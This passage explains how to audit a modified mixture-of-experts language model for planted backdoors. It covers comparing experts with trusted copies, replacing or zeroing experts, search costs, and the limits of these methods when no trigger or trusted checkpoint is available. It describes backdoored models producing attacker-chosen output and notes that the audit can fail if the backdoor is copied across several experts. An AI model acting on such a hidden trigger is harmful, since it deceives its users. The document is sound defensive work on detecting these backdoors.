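Suppose a company downloads a modified version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that its publisher advertises as better at classifying news. The company can get the original model from its developer. An audit could combine the interventions as follows:

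1. Compare all the weights with the original, including the routers and attention layers. If every weight matches, the publisher has added nothing to the weights and the audit can stop. Otherwise, the comparison shows which parts have changed.
2. Run a broad collection of natural text through the suspect model. Record how many tokens and prompts reach each expert, and add text for the least covered ones.
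3. Whenever an expert runs, give the same input to its trusted copy and measure how much the two outputs differ. For experts that still have few tokens, run both copies on ordinary tokens as well and discard the outputs.
4. Replace the most suspicious experts with their trusted copies, separately and together, and compare the model's answers before and after. Repeat this with an equal number of less suspicious experts.

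In step 3, both copies need to receive the same input. If the auditor ran the two models side by side, changes in early layers would alter the inputs to later ones, so unmodified experts would appear to have changed.

As in the Mixtral audit described earlier, a large difference in outputs is a reason to investigate an expert but doesn't prove that the change is malicious. Legitimate training on news would also change the experts that handle news.

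A more serious limitation of step 4 is that the comparison shows no sign of the backdoor if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, because the suspect model then behaves normally both before and after the replacement. Replacement is most informative when the auditor already has a suspicious answer. For example, the backdoored DeepSeek-MoE once produced the attacker's insult on an ordinary news article. An auditor could run that article again with the randomness in the model's output switched off and, if the insult returned, check whether replacing certain experts removed it.

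With such a prompt, the auditor could replace half the experts, see whether the insult remained, and keep halving the group that contained the expert responsible. Thirteen rounds would be enough to find a single essential expert among 6,144, without testing them one at a time. This search could fail if several experts held copies of the backdoor, because replacing one copy would leave the others working.

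Replacing experts with the originals can also repair a model when no trigger is known. In Wang and colleagues' test, restoring two experts stopped the attack on all 200 triggered prompts, even though the altered attention layers remained. A company could restore every expert it couldn't explain and keep the rest of the modified model. This would discard any useful training in the restored experts, so the company should check the model's accuracy on news again. If most of the model needed restoring, it would be better to use the original.

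### What the audit costs

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts each. It has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. The other 27.2 billion belong to the 120 experts per layer that don't run, so each expert has about 4.7 million parameters.

The table gives an illustrative compute budget. Each entry is the number of tokens the model could process normally with the same computation. The estimate for the replacement tests is based on 200 prompts of 300 tokens each, including the answers.

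| Step | Cost in normal tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Run 10 million tokens and record the routing | 10 million |
| Run the trusted copy of each selected expert on the same inputs | 5.5 million |
| Run every expert and its trusted copy on 1 million tokens | 18 million |
| Replace 20 suspicious experts and 20 others, one at a time | 2.4 million |
| Total | about 36 million |

A common estimate is that a model needs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. At that rate, a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would get through the whole budget in about 20 minutes. A real audit would take longer, perhaps several times as long, because models generate answers less efficiently than they read prompts. Keeping both models in memory at 16 bits per weight would take about 122 gigabytes.

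An auditor could force, zero and replace all 6,144 experts one at a time. With the same 200 prompts, this would require processing 1.1 billion tokens, which would take an estimated 10 hours or so on the same processor. It would produce 3.7 million answers, so software would have to do most of the checking. Replacing every pair of experts within a layer, which might matter for an attack that uses two, would require processing 23 billion tokens and take about nine days.

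These runs take little computation compared with training a large model. The main obstacle is that the trigger is missing, and without it none of these runs is likely to produce the attacker's output. Using more computation on the same clean prompts would not solve this.

Other detectors could help by supplying a prompt to test. In the Harry Potter example from Haselhorst and colleagues, the test prompts also included expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises. An auditor who noticed these alongside the ordinary questions about Harry Potter could try combining the two. If the combination produced the hidden quotation, the auditor could then replace experts to see which ones the quotation depended on.

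### Without a trusted checkpoint, or without the weights

An auditor who has the weights but no trusted copy can still record the routing, find natural inputs that activate each expert, force experts to run, or set their outputs to zero. If the auditor has a prompt that triggers the backdoor, zeroing can show which experts the behaviour depends on. In Wang and colleagues' test, zeroing was as effective as restoring the original weights.

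Without a trusted copy, however, the auditor can't easily tell whether an expert's strange output comes from tampering or normal specialisation. Zeroing an expert removes its useful work along with any backdoor. Blocking the least used experts requires neither a trusted copy nor a trigger, but it noticeably harmed both models in the tests described earlier. Before accepting such losses, an auditor should try to identify the public model the suspect model was made from, because even a slightly different version could help narrow the search.

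An auditor who can access the model only through an online service can't use any of the four interventions directly. They can send prompts that resemble an expert's likely specialty, but can't check whether the expert ran. Even exact probabilities for every next token would not be enough to tell. *Router Drift Control* (2026) explains that two different choices of experts can produce the same layer output, and therefore the same token probabilities if everything else is equal.

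An auditor who can only query the service is limited to ordinary behavioural tests. If the service claims to run a public model, the auditor can run that model locally and compare the answers. Differences could come from a backdoor, but also from quantization, hidden instructions or harmless fine-tuning. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can test it directly, along with similar strings that should have no effect. Any test that involves individual experts would require the provider to run the audit or give the auditor access to the weights.
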